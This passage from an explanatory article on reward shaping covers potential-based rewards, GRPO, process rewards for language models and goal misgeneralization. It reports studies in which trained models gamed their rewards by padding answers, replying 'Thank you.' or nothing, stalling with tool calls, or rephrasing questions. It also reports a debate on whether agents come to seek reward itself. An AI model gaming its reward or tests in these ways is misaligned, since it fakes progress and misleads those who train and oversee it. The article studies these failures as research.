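The invariance theorem covers this design, including potentials that change as the network learns. The training program recalculates the shaping rewards for stored experience whenever it updates the network. An earlier system, RL-VLM-F, used the learned score directly as the reward, so wrong preferences could change what the agent was trying to do. With a potential, wrong preferences should only make learning less efficient, which is why Müller and Kudenko can use a small, inexpensive model. They report faster learning on simulated robot tasks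 in Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, though the gains depended on how accurate the preferences were.

Calling a score a potential isn't enough to get this protection. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses the similarity between the current scene and a written goal, such as an open drawer, as its "potential". But it also adds a bonus that grows with the similarity and is never subtracted later. With the default settings, a robot that holds still at a similarity of 0.9 collects about 0.44 from this bonus at every step. If success ends the episode, the robot may earn more reward by stopping just short of success.

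Zhang and colleagues report that adding this reward to hand-written dense rewards made robots learn faster and succeed more often. In a separate test, the similarity score ranked successive stages of a task correctly 72% of the time. These results suggest that the added reward is useful, but a better-trained robot might still learn to collect it instead of finishing the task.

### Choosing between the two

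General dense rewards are popular in robotics because a designer can write one directly from sensor readings and include permanent preferences, such as using less energy or moving smoothly. A potential can't express these preferences because it doesn't change how policies rank. If saving energy is a real aim, a penalty for energy use belongs in the task reward. Knox and colleagues similarly note that a trade-off can improve the overall result only when it is between two real aims, not between a real aim and a hint.

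Potential-based shaping keeps bad hints from overriding the task reward, but the designer has to handle final states correctly and choose the right offset for the potential. Even so, its weights can be easier to tune than those of direct rewards, as Jeon and colleagues found with a modified formula.

Shaping covered by the guarantee also preserves any mistakes in the task reward. In the driving example, a crash halfway earns 3 more than staying parked, and an exact potential doesn't change that difference. Booth and colleagues therefore advise designers to define two rewards, one to state the task and one to help the agent learn. Knox recommends plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the task return stays flat or falls, the agent is getting better at collecting the shaping reward but not at the task.

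## Do step-by-step rewards work the same way in training language models?

Step-by-step rewards help language models the same way graded rewards help a robot arm, by giving failed attempts different scores. Models also exploit these rewards in familiar ways, by padding their answers or never finishing. But many language models now learn well without step-by-step rewards, because they can already solve some of the training problems and a program can check the results.

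When a language model solves a problem in steps, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next step, such as a line of algebra. An *outcome reward* scores only the result, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* scores individual steps and often comes from a *process reward model*, a second network trained to judge whether a step is correct or useful.

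### When every answer in a group fails

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm gives each answer an *advantage*:

A = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

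Training makes every token of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and one is right. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the question adds nothing to the update, as when every corridor episode in a batch fails. The same happens if all eight are right.

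If each of n answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, all n get the same reward with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the term "silent group" for this case. The remaining groups contain both right and wrong answers:

| Chance that an answer is right | Mixed groups, 8 answers | Mixed groups, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
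| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 28% |

One algorithm, DAPO, discards groups of answers that all received the same reward and samples more questions until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still learns nothing from questions it always fails.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead proposes a fixed advantage of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. When all eight answers in a group are wrong, training then pushes the model away from all of them, which on average raises the chance that at least one of eight will succeed. However, this push is usually very small when success is rare, because a small change to the model then has little effect on its chance of success.

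In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of questions for which the model gave only wrong answers correlated at −0.86 with its performance across training checkpoints. That doesn't prove that groups of all-wrong answers hold models back, since a weaker model would fail more questions anyway.

### Scoring the steps of a failed answer

Suppose one failed answer goes wrong in its first line, while another has six correct lines followed by an arithmetic slip. An outcome reward gives both 0. A process reward can encourage the six correct lines and discourage the slip, even if every other answer in the group is also wrong.

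The benefit depends on how well the scores reflect closeness to a solution. If seven of eight wrong answers score −1 and the other scores −0.5, the average is about −0.94, so the higher-scoring answer has a positive advantage. *CoRPO* (2025) treats this as a fault because training then reinforces a known wrong answer. Graded rewards are meant to do this when that answer is closer to a solution. But if it scored higher only for its style, the model learns to improve the style of its wrong answers.

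Outcome rewards also carry some information about steps, as Sullivan and Koller showed in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025). Suppose four of eight answers share the same opening lines, and three of those four are right, compared with one of the other four. GRPO then gives each right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1, so the advantages for the shared opening sum to 2, and training makes that opening more likely. This works only when a group contains both right and wrong answers, so process rewards help most when the whole group fails.

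### Rewarding progress

A step can be correct without being useful. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reward for a step should be how much the step changes the model's chance of eventually reaching the right answer.

Suppose this chance is 0.3 at the start, 0.5 after the first step, 0.45 after the second and 0 after a fatal mistake in the third. The progress rewards are then 0.2, −0.05 and −0.45. The first step gets credit even though the final answer is wrong.

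These rewards are differences in potential, with the chance of success as the potential and γ = 1. They add up to −0.3 for every failed answer from this starting point and 0.7 for every correct one, so their total contains no more information than the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues get extra information by crediting each step with its own change in the chance of success and ignoring later changes. The invariance theorem concerns full returns, so it doesn't cover this method.

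The chance of success also depends on which model finishes the solution. Setlur and colleagues use a separate model, the *prover*, to complete the solution many times from each point. They train a network to predict the prover's success rate. If the model being trained were its own prover, the average update would be the same as with outcome rewards alone. A very strong prover is no better, because it can recover from almost any bad step.

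Suppose a step raises a model's chance of success, p, from 0.2 to 0.4. A prover that gets K attempts, and succeeds if any of them is right, has a success rate of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With four attempts, the step raises this rate by 0.28, a clearer signal than the 0.2 increase with one attempt. With 32 attempts, it raises the rate by only 0.0008.

Some earlier methods rewarded each step for the chance of success after it, instead of the change in that chance. When Setlur and colleagues tried this with a strong prover, the trained model only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve a rephrased question, so every rephrasing earns a high score, while a reward for progress would give it about zero. This is the same mistake as rewarding the corridor agent for its position at every step.

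They compared progress rewards with outcome rewards on mathematics problems, using Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards to the outcome reward raised test accuracy by more than 7%, whereas earlier automated process rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. For the smaller model, adding progress rewards also achieved the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, so a prover can be useful even when it is weaker than the model it helps to train.

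### Step rewards from a proof checker

Learned scores can be wrong, but in formal mathematics a program can check each step exactly. In Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, a proof is typically a sequence of commands called tactics. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used Lean's error messages as process rewards.

Each tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones score −0.1. The later tactics get the lower score even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on the faulty one. The training program subtracts the group's average outcome from each score, then adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic.

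If all four proofs in a group fail, the average outcome is 0, so every outcome advantage is also 0. The tactic scores still push the model away from errors twice as strongly as from valid steps.

Kim and Yun trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved within 32 and 64 attempts.

| Model and test | Before training | Outcome only | Outcome and tactics |
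|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 55.9, 56.7 | 55.7, 57.9 | 57.1, 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 17.2, 19.1 | 17.4, 19.0 | 18.6, 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | 54.9, 57.2 | 55.3, 57.4 | 56.3, 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet | 16.8, 17.7 | 16.8, 17.6 | 17.6, 18.5 |

Adding tactic scores to outcome rewards raises the share of problems solved by 0 to 1.4 percentage points. The gains are small, but they require almost no extra computation because the training program already runs Lean on every proof. The finer grading may not explain all of the improvement. When every tactic in a failed proof scored −0.1, STP-Lean solved 57.7% and 58.7% of the MiniF2F problems, about as many as with the two separate penalties, though it did worse on ProofNet.

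Lean checks only whether a tactic is valid, so a tactic can pass without helping the proof. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation and then called a tactic that can't handle that kind of problem. Only the last tactic got the larger penalty. The nine substitutions were valid but didn't advance the proof, so a good progress reward would have given them roughly zero.

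Kim and Yun explain their scores through an ideal potential, the chance that a partial proof can still become a complete one. This chance rises along a correct proof and drops to zero at the first error. They don't know or estimate it, and use three fixed scores as a rough substitute, so they don't claim to guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

The paper shows that the scores in any single proof can be written as differences in potential. But any list of numbers can be written that way, and the theorem requires one potential that works for all proofs. Here the same opening tactic scores 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it fails, so no potential based only on the proof so far can produce both scores.

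### Padding, stalling and "Thank you"

DeepSeek considered process reward models for R1 but decided against them for three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Finally, DeepSeek wrote that a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up with new exploits would take more computing power and complicate training.

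DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It said its failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work. Its R1-Zero model, which was rewarded only by rules that checked answers and formatting, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

The way a designer combines step scores can create an exploit even if every score is reasonable. In this made-up example, a model writes a wrong solution with one bad step, then pads it with five easy but correct steps, such as 2 + 2 = 4.

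| Response | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.8 | −0.54 |
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.3 | −1.53 |
| Wrong solution with padding | The same, plus five steps at 0.9 | 6.5 | 0.81 | 0.3 | −2.06 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Padding raises the sum from 2.0 to 6.5, above the correct solution. Even an extra reward of 1 for the right answer would bring the correct solution to only 4.5. Averaging the rewards instead makes the exploit harder but doesn't prevent it, since 26 easy steps would be enough to overtake the correct solution.

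*Reasoning without Regret* (2025) gives a limit on repeatable step rewards similar to the corridor's. Reaching the target is better than looping forever only if each reward is less than (1 − γ) times the target's value, with a small allowance for error. The limit is 0.01 for a target worth 1 when γ = 0.99, and zero for any target without discounting.

The logarithm column follows a formula in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which sets the reward for a step to the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. These rewards are never positive, so padding can't raise the total. But a short response avoids penalties, just as a CartPole agent does by dropping the pole early.

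In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared using the sum of step scores with using the minimum in real training. They trained a process reward model on human judgments of individual steps, then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model. In their minimum-based method, the worst step and all the steps before it each get the worst step's score, while later steps get nothing.

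With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. In one example, the reward model gave high scores to planning steps and low scores to incorrect solution steps, so training encouraged the model to plan without solving anything.

With the minimum, the model matched the accuracy of training with outcome rewards alone on one of the tests, in about 30% of the training steps. But around step 270 it began to exploit the reward model, writing replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, regardless of whether anything follows, so it gave these replies high scores. Although the minimum removes the reward for adding easy steps, the model can raise its reward by leaving out difficult ones.

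Cheng and colleagues found that checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this. The mixed method had the best average score, 53.3, compared with 48.3 for outcome rewards alone. Most of that difference comes from one small test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60 to 82.5, so the improvement in stability is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

Answer checks can fail too. In another run with both kinds of reward, the checker began to accept some long and highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

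### Long tasks with many actions

*Agents* here are language models that take dozens of actions before anyone checks the result. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that when outcome rewards work poorly on such tasks, the cause is often too few attempts at each task. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. The agent got 1 if it passed every test of the final result and 0 otherwise.

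The training used 32 attempts per task instead of the usual eight or fewer, and groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about 10 updates. The model's completion rate on standard test tasks rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. Using groups of eight lowered the result by 16.4 points, but also cut the total number of attempts to a quarter. Giving partial credit for each test passed lowered the result by 1.8 points. Each version was run only once, so this doesn't show that partial credit does harm, but there is no sign that the model needed it.

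A similar method raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 31.3% to 47.9%. The reward depended almost entirely on the outcome, with a small extra penalty for failing to produce a usable repair.

So outcome rewards alone are now enough for many mathematics, app and software tasks, provided the model sometimes succeeds, a program can check the result and the developer can afford many attempts. The AppWorld training used 2,880 attempts per update and about 259,000 in total. Step rewards may still be worthwhile when each attempt is expensive.

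Partial credit can also encourage an agent to keep going for too long. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, rewards the number of tests passed. It warns that an agent may prolong its work just to pass more tests, so it monitors the number of turns.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found that step rewards did help on a long task. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on four stages of editing film trailers. The longest, Fine Cut, adds sound and transitions and took more than 60 turns on average, versus 30–40 for the others. Another language model scored each turn, and the researchers either kept the weight of these scores at 0.5 or reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

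| Training reward | Fine Cut score | Score on all tasks | Runs cut off | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61.4 |
| Outcome only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52.2 |
| Outcome and process, fixed weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% | 165.8 |
| Outcome and process, weight reduced to zero | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% | 99.5 |

With the fixed weight, the agent kept inspecting material and calling tools until it ran out of time. Its process reward continued to rise while its outcome score fell, which is the warning sign Knox recommends looking for. Reducing the weight to zero largely prevented this and raised the Fine Cut score further, from 0.239 to 0.293. On the other three tasks, the average score was 0.568 with this approach, close to the 0.559 with outcome rewards alone.

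Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut benefits because its runs mix good and bad turns. The scoring model rated 17% of the untrained agent's turns on this task as good and 36% as bad, but an outcome reward gives every turn in a run the same credit. The same model supplied the process rewards, so its ratings aren't independent evidence for this explanation. The Fine Cut test also contained only 26 tasks.

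Removing the shaping reward early ruined the robot arm's training in Park and colleagues' experiment, but it helped the editing agent. A likely reason is that the editing agent could already complete its tasks by then, and its outcome scores gave partial credit for quality, so it could still learn from those scores after the process rewards stopped.

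## Does an agent trained on intermediate rewards come to pursue them for their own sake?

An agent can come to pursue an intermediate step for its own sake, even if that step never earned a reward. In one experiment, agents rewarded only for opening chests learned to hoard keys. Rewarding such steps directly could plausibly strengthen this tendency, but the experiment didn't use shaping, so it doesn't show how much difference shaping makes.

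### A bad reward or a badly learned goal

The circling bicycle earned more reward by circling than by riding to its target, so its reward was flawed. But an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that favours the right behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe agents that competently pursue a goal that worked well in training but works badly in new situations. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, and use *specification gaming* for cases where the designer's specification is flawed.

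Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that we can distinguish goal misgeneralization from a flawed reward by how the agent scores on its training reward. The bicycle agent that rides in circles scores highly, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly.

Suppose the corridor agent has trained with exact potential-based shaping and always walks right to the goal in cell 4. The designer then moves the goal to cell 0, starts the agent in cell 2 and updates the potentials to match. If the agent still walks right, it misses the goal and loses potential with each step, so neither the goal reward nor the shaping reward favours walking right. The agent has learned to go right instead of going to the goal. The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this, because going right and going to the goal were both optimal policies in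 the original corridor.

The two faults can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. An agent may train on a flawed reward and then generalize badly from it.

### Coins, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent did this much less often if the coin's position had been random in just 2% of the training levels.

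In a maze game, agents learned to reach a yellow line, but their training did not show whether colour or shape mattered. When they later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they went to the gem 89% of the time.

The keys experiment is the most relevant to intermediate rewards. The agent needed a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

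Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn such goals because they are less sparse than the real one. If so, a bonus for each key might make hoarding worse. But none of these experiments compared agents trained with and without shaping, so they don't isolate its effect. Researchers could test this directly by training one group of agents on the chest reward alone, another with a bonus for each key and a third with an exact potential for holding keys, then putting all three in mazes with spare keys.

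Changing how the training levels are chosen may also help. An agent trained for the highest average return can neglect rare levels. If the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000, ignoring it there barely lowers the average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best possible return, so neglecting even one level can matter a great deal. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises the average, but not when it approximately minimises the worst shortfall. In grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust, though they didn't always find a policy that minimises the worst shortfall. Exact potential-based shaping leaves these shortfalls unchanged, so in principle a designer could use both.

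### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner argues in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is mainly a signal that changes the agent during training, and that the trained agent won't necessarily seek it.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the habits that led to it, such as recognising trash, gripping it and carrying it to the can. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that knowledge doesn't give it a reason to press the button, because training has strengthened its trash-handling and not its interest in the button.

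Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that produced it, but withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022. In the revised essay, he argues that training makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A 2023 note limits the discussion to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

Training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, for example, training also selects for agents that go to red objects.

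If this is right, the designer's reason for adding a reward doesn't affect what the agent learns from it. A bonus for picking up a key strengthens key-collecting, whether the designer meant the bonus to mark a goal or to give a hint. Turner mentions shaping only in a footnote, as the main exception to practitioners' habit of using rewards to express how good an outcome is.

However, how much an action is strengthened depends on the total reward that follows it. An exact potential adds the same amount to every return from a given start, so on average it doesn't push a REINFORCE agent toward keys any harder than the task reward does. A bonus that the agent keeps does add to that push. In practice, algorithms such as PPO often judge an action by the next few rewards plus an estimate of the rest. While those estimates are poor, even an exact potential can strengthen the step that raised the potential.

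### Objections and Turner's answers

The essay drew a long discussion among AI alignment researchers. Paul Christiano argued that if an agent understands the world well, choosing actions because they lead to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking unless the reward matches task completion perfectly, which Christiano considered an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that even small mismatches may be enough to favour reward-seeking. For example, a system trained on human ratings can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like.

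This objection is especially strong for ordinary shaping bonuses, because they reward something other than completing the task. It is weaker for exact potentials, which leave the task reward's ranking of policies unchanged.

Turner replied that Christiano's account fits the simplest policy-gradient methods better than it fits algorithms such as DQN. An agent that could foresee how a reward would change it might also avoid that reward, as people avoid addictive drugs. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent capable of such predictions would also predict the higher reward and pursue it. Turner expected agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main aim.

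Wei Dai described how reward-seeking might begin. An agent that can observe its own reward might become curious about the number and consider trying to raise it. Any small change that made it more willing to try would increase its reward, so training would reinforce the change. Quintin Pope answered that a policy-gradient method can't reinforce something the agent has never tried. Matthew Gray thought one try would probably be enough. Turner agreed that training would strengthen such a motive if the agent already had it, but doubted that the agent would have it, because simpler habits would already be earning the reward.

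Richard Ngo thought Turner had greatly overstated his case. Rewarding an agent for lying, for example, will still tend to make it less honest. Turner accepted this common-sense claim, which is reason enough to be cautious about rewarding intermediate steps that would be harmful as goals. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk said their earlier paper on learned optimization had already explained that trained agents needn't pursue their training reward.

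The discussion is mostly about future agents and includes little experimental evidence. Turner accepts that in a small task, an algorithm that keeps updating the value of every state will eventually learn a policy that maximises reward. The corridor agent that steps back and forth for bonuses is an example. The disagreement is about agents in environments too large to explore fully.

### Byrnes on designing reward functions

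Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, took a middle position in reply to Turner. In an agent's first few successes, reward and task completion usually coincide, so the agent might come to want either or both. Byrnes would therefore say only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

Byrnes argues elsewhere that reward function design should be its own research field. The reward function is a tiny part of a program but greatly affects the result. If a designer swaps the rewards for winning and losing a board game, the same algorithm becomes very good at losing. Yet a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may contain only a few paragraphs on choosing the reward, with the rest about maximising it.

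This matters to Byrnes because future AI with human-like general intelligence may be built around reinforcement learning, and nobody knows what reward would make such a system care about people. A penalty for lying, for example, is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes thinks the human brain may offer clues, since its built-in rewards sometimes lead to compassion and respect for norms.

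Byrnes uses "specification gaming" for a reward function that rewards behaviour the programmer didn't want, and "goal misgeneralization" for an agent's learned value estimates departing from the reward function. An agent that plans ahead uses those estimates to judge a plan before carrying it out, so the actual reward may come too late to correct a mistake. For example, people who refuse an addictive drug have learned to see it as bad, even though taking it would be rewarding.

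This definition is narrower than Langosco and colleagues', which is based on behaviour. In CoinRun, the value estimates were highest just before the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, in 114 trials, every agent that reached it went through and kept going right. The policy and the value estimates were therefore based on different substitutes for the coin, and correcting the estimates alone might not have corrected the behaviour.

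Byrnes lists shaping as one tool for the proposed field, alongside curiosity rewards and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. Shaping can help an agent learn a task that the designer has already expressed as a reward, but it can't supply the missing reward for caring about people.

### When the environment changes

A potential-based reward can also turn into a reward for a particular action, depending on how the programmer writes it. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, X and Y. Button 1 takes it to X and button 2 takes it to Y, even if it is already there. Each step that starts in Y earns a task reward of 1, the task never ends, and γ is 0.9. The potential is 0 in X and 1 in Y.

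A programmer can calculate the shaping reward from the room the agent reaches or from the button it presses. Both methods give the same numbers because each button always leads to the same room. Now suppose someone swaps the buttons, so that button 1 leads to Y and button 2 leads to X. The table shows the task reward plus the shaping reward.

| Room and button | Before the swap | After, calculated from the room reached | After, calculated from the button |
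|---|---|---|---|
| X, button 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| X, button 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Y, button 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Y, button 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the program uses the room reached, an agent retrained after the swap learns to press button 1 and stays in Y. If the program uses the button pressed, the agent learns to keep pressing button 2 and stays in X forever, with a shaped return of 9 and no task reward. Button 2 was only a way to reach Y, but the reward now favours pressing it for its own sake. In this example, the problem arises only if the potential of Y is above 0.5, whereas a reward calculated from the room reached avoids it at any size.

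That safety depends on retraining. An agent that keeps its old policy will press button 2 after the swap under either version.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) give a similar three-state example in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which is about inferring rewards from demonstrations. An expert who always presses button 2 might be trying to reach Y or might just like the button, and an observer can't tell which from the demonstrations. Their method can learn a reward that depends only on the state, or one that also depends on the action.

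They tested both in a maze where the agent had to go around the left side of a wall in training and the right side afterwards. Agents retrained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. In another test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. With the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forward and scored 130.3 on average over five runs, compared with 315.5 when trained on the true reward. With the alternative methods, it didn't move forward at all.

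These experiments come closer to isolating shaping, because they compare rewards that depend on actions with rewards that don't. But an algorithm had inferred the rewards, and the researchers trained new policies on them. The results show that a reward can carry over assumptions from an old environment, not that a trained agent keeps pursuing an intermediate reward.

Fu and colleagues also overstate their result when they say that a reward can be safe under every change in the environment only if it depends on the current state alone. Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the action, and an exact potential-based term is safe even though it depends on the next state.

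A shaping reward that depends on the next state won't necessarily stay harmless when the environment changes, though, because some are harmless only while they average out to zero. In Grześ's example, an action leads to each of two states half the time, so adding 50 for one and subtracting 50 for the other changes nothing on average. If the first state becomes 60% likely, the action gains an average of 10. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that was equivalent to the true one in the old environment can give an action any average value in the new one.
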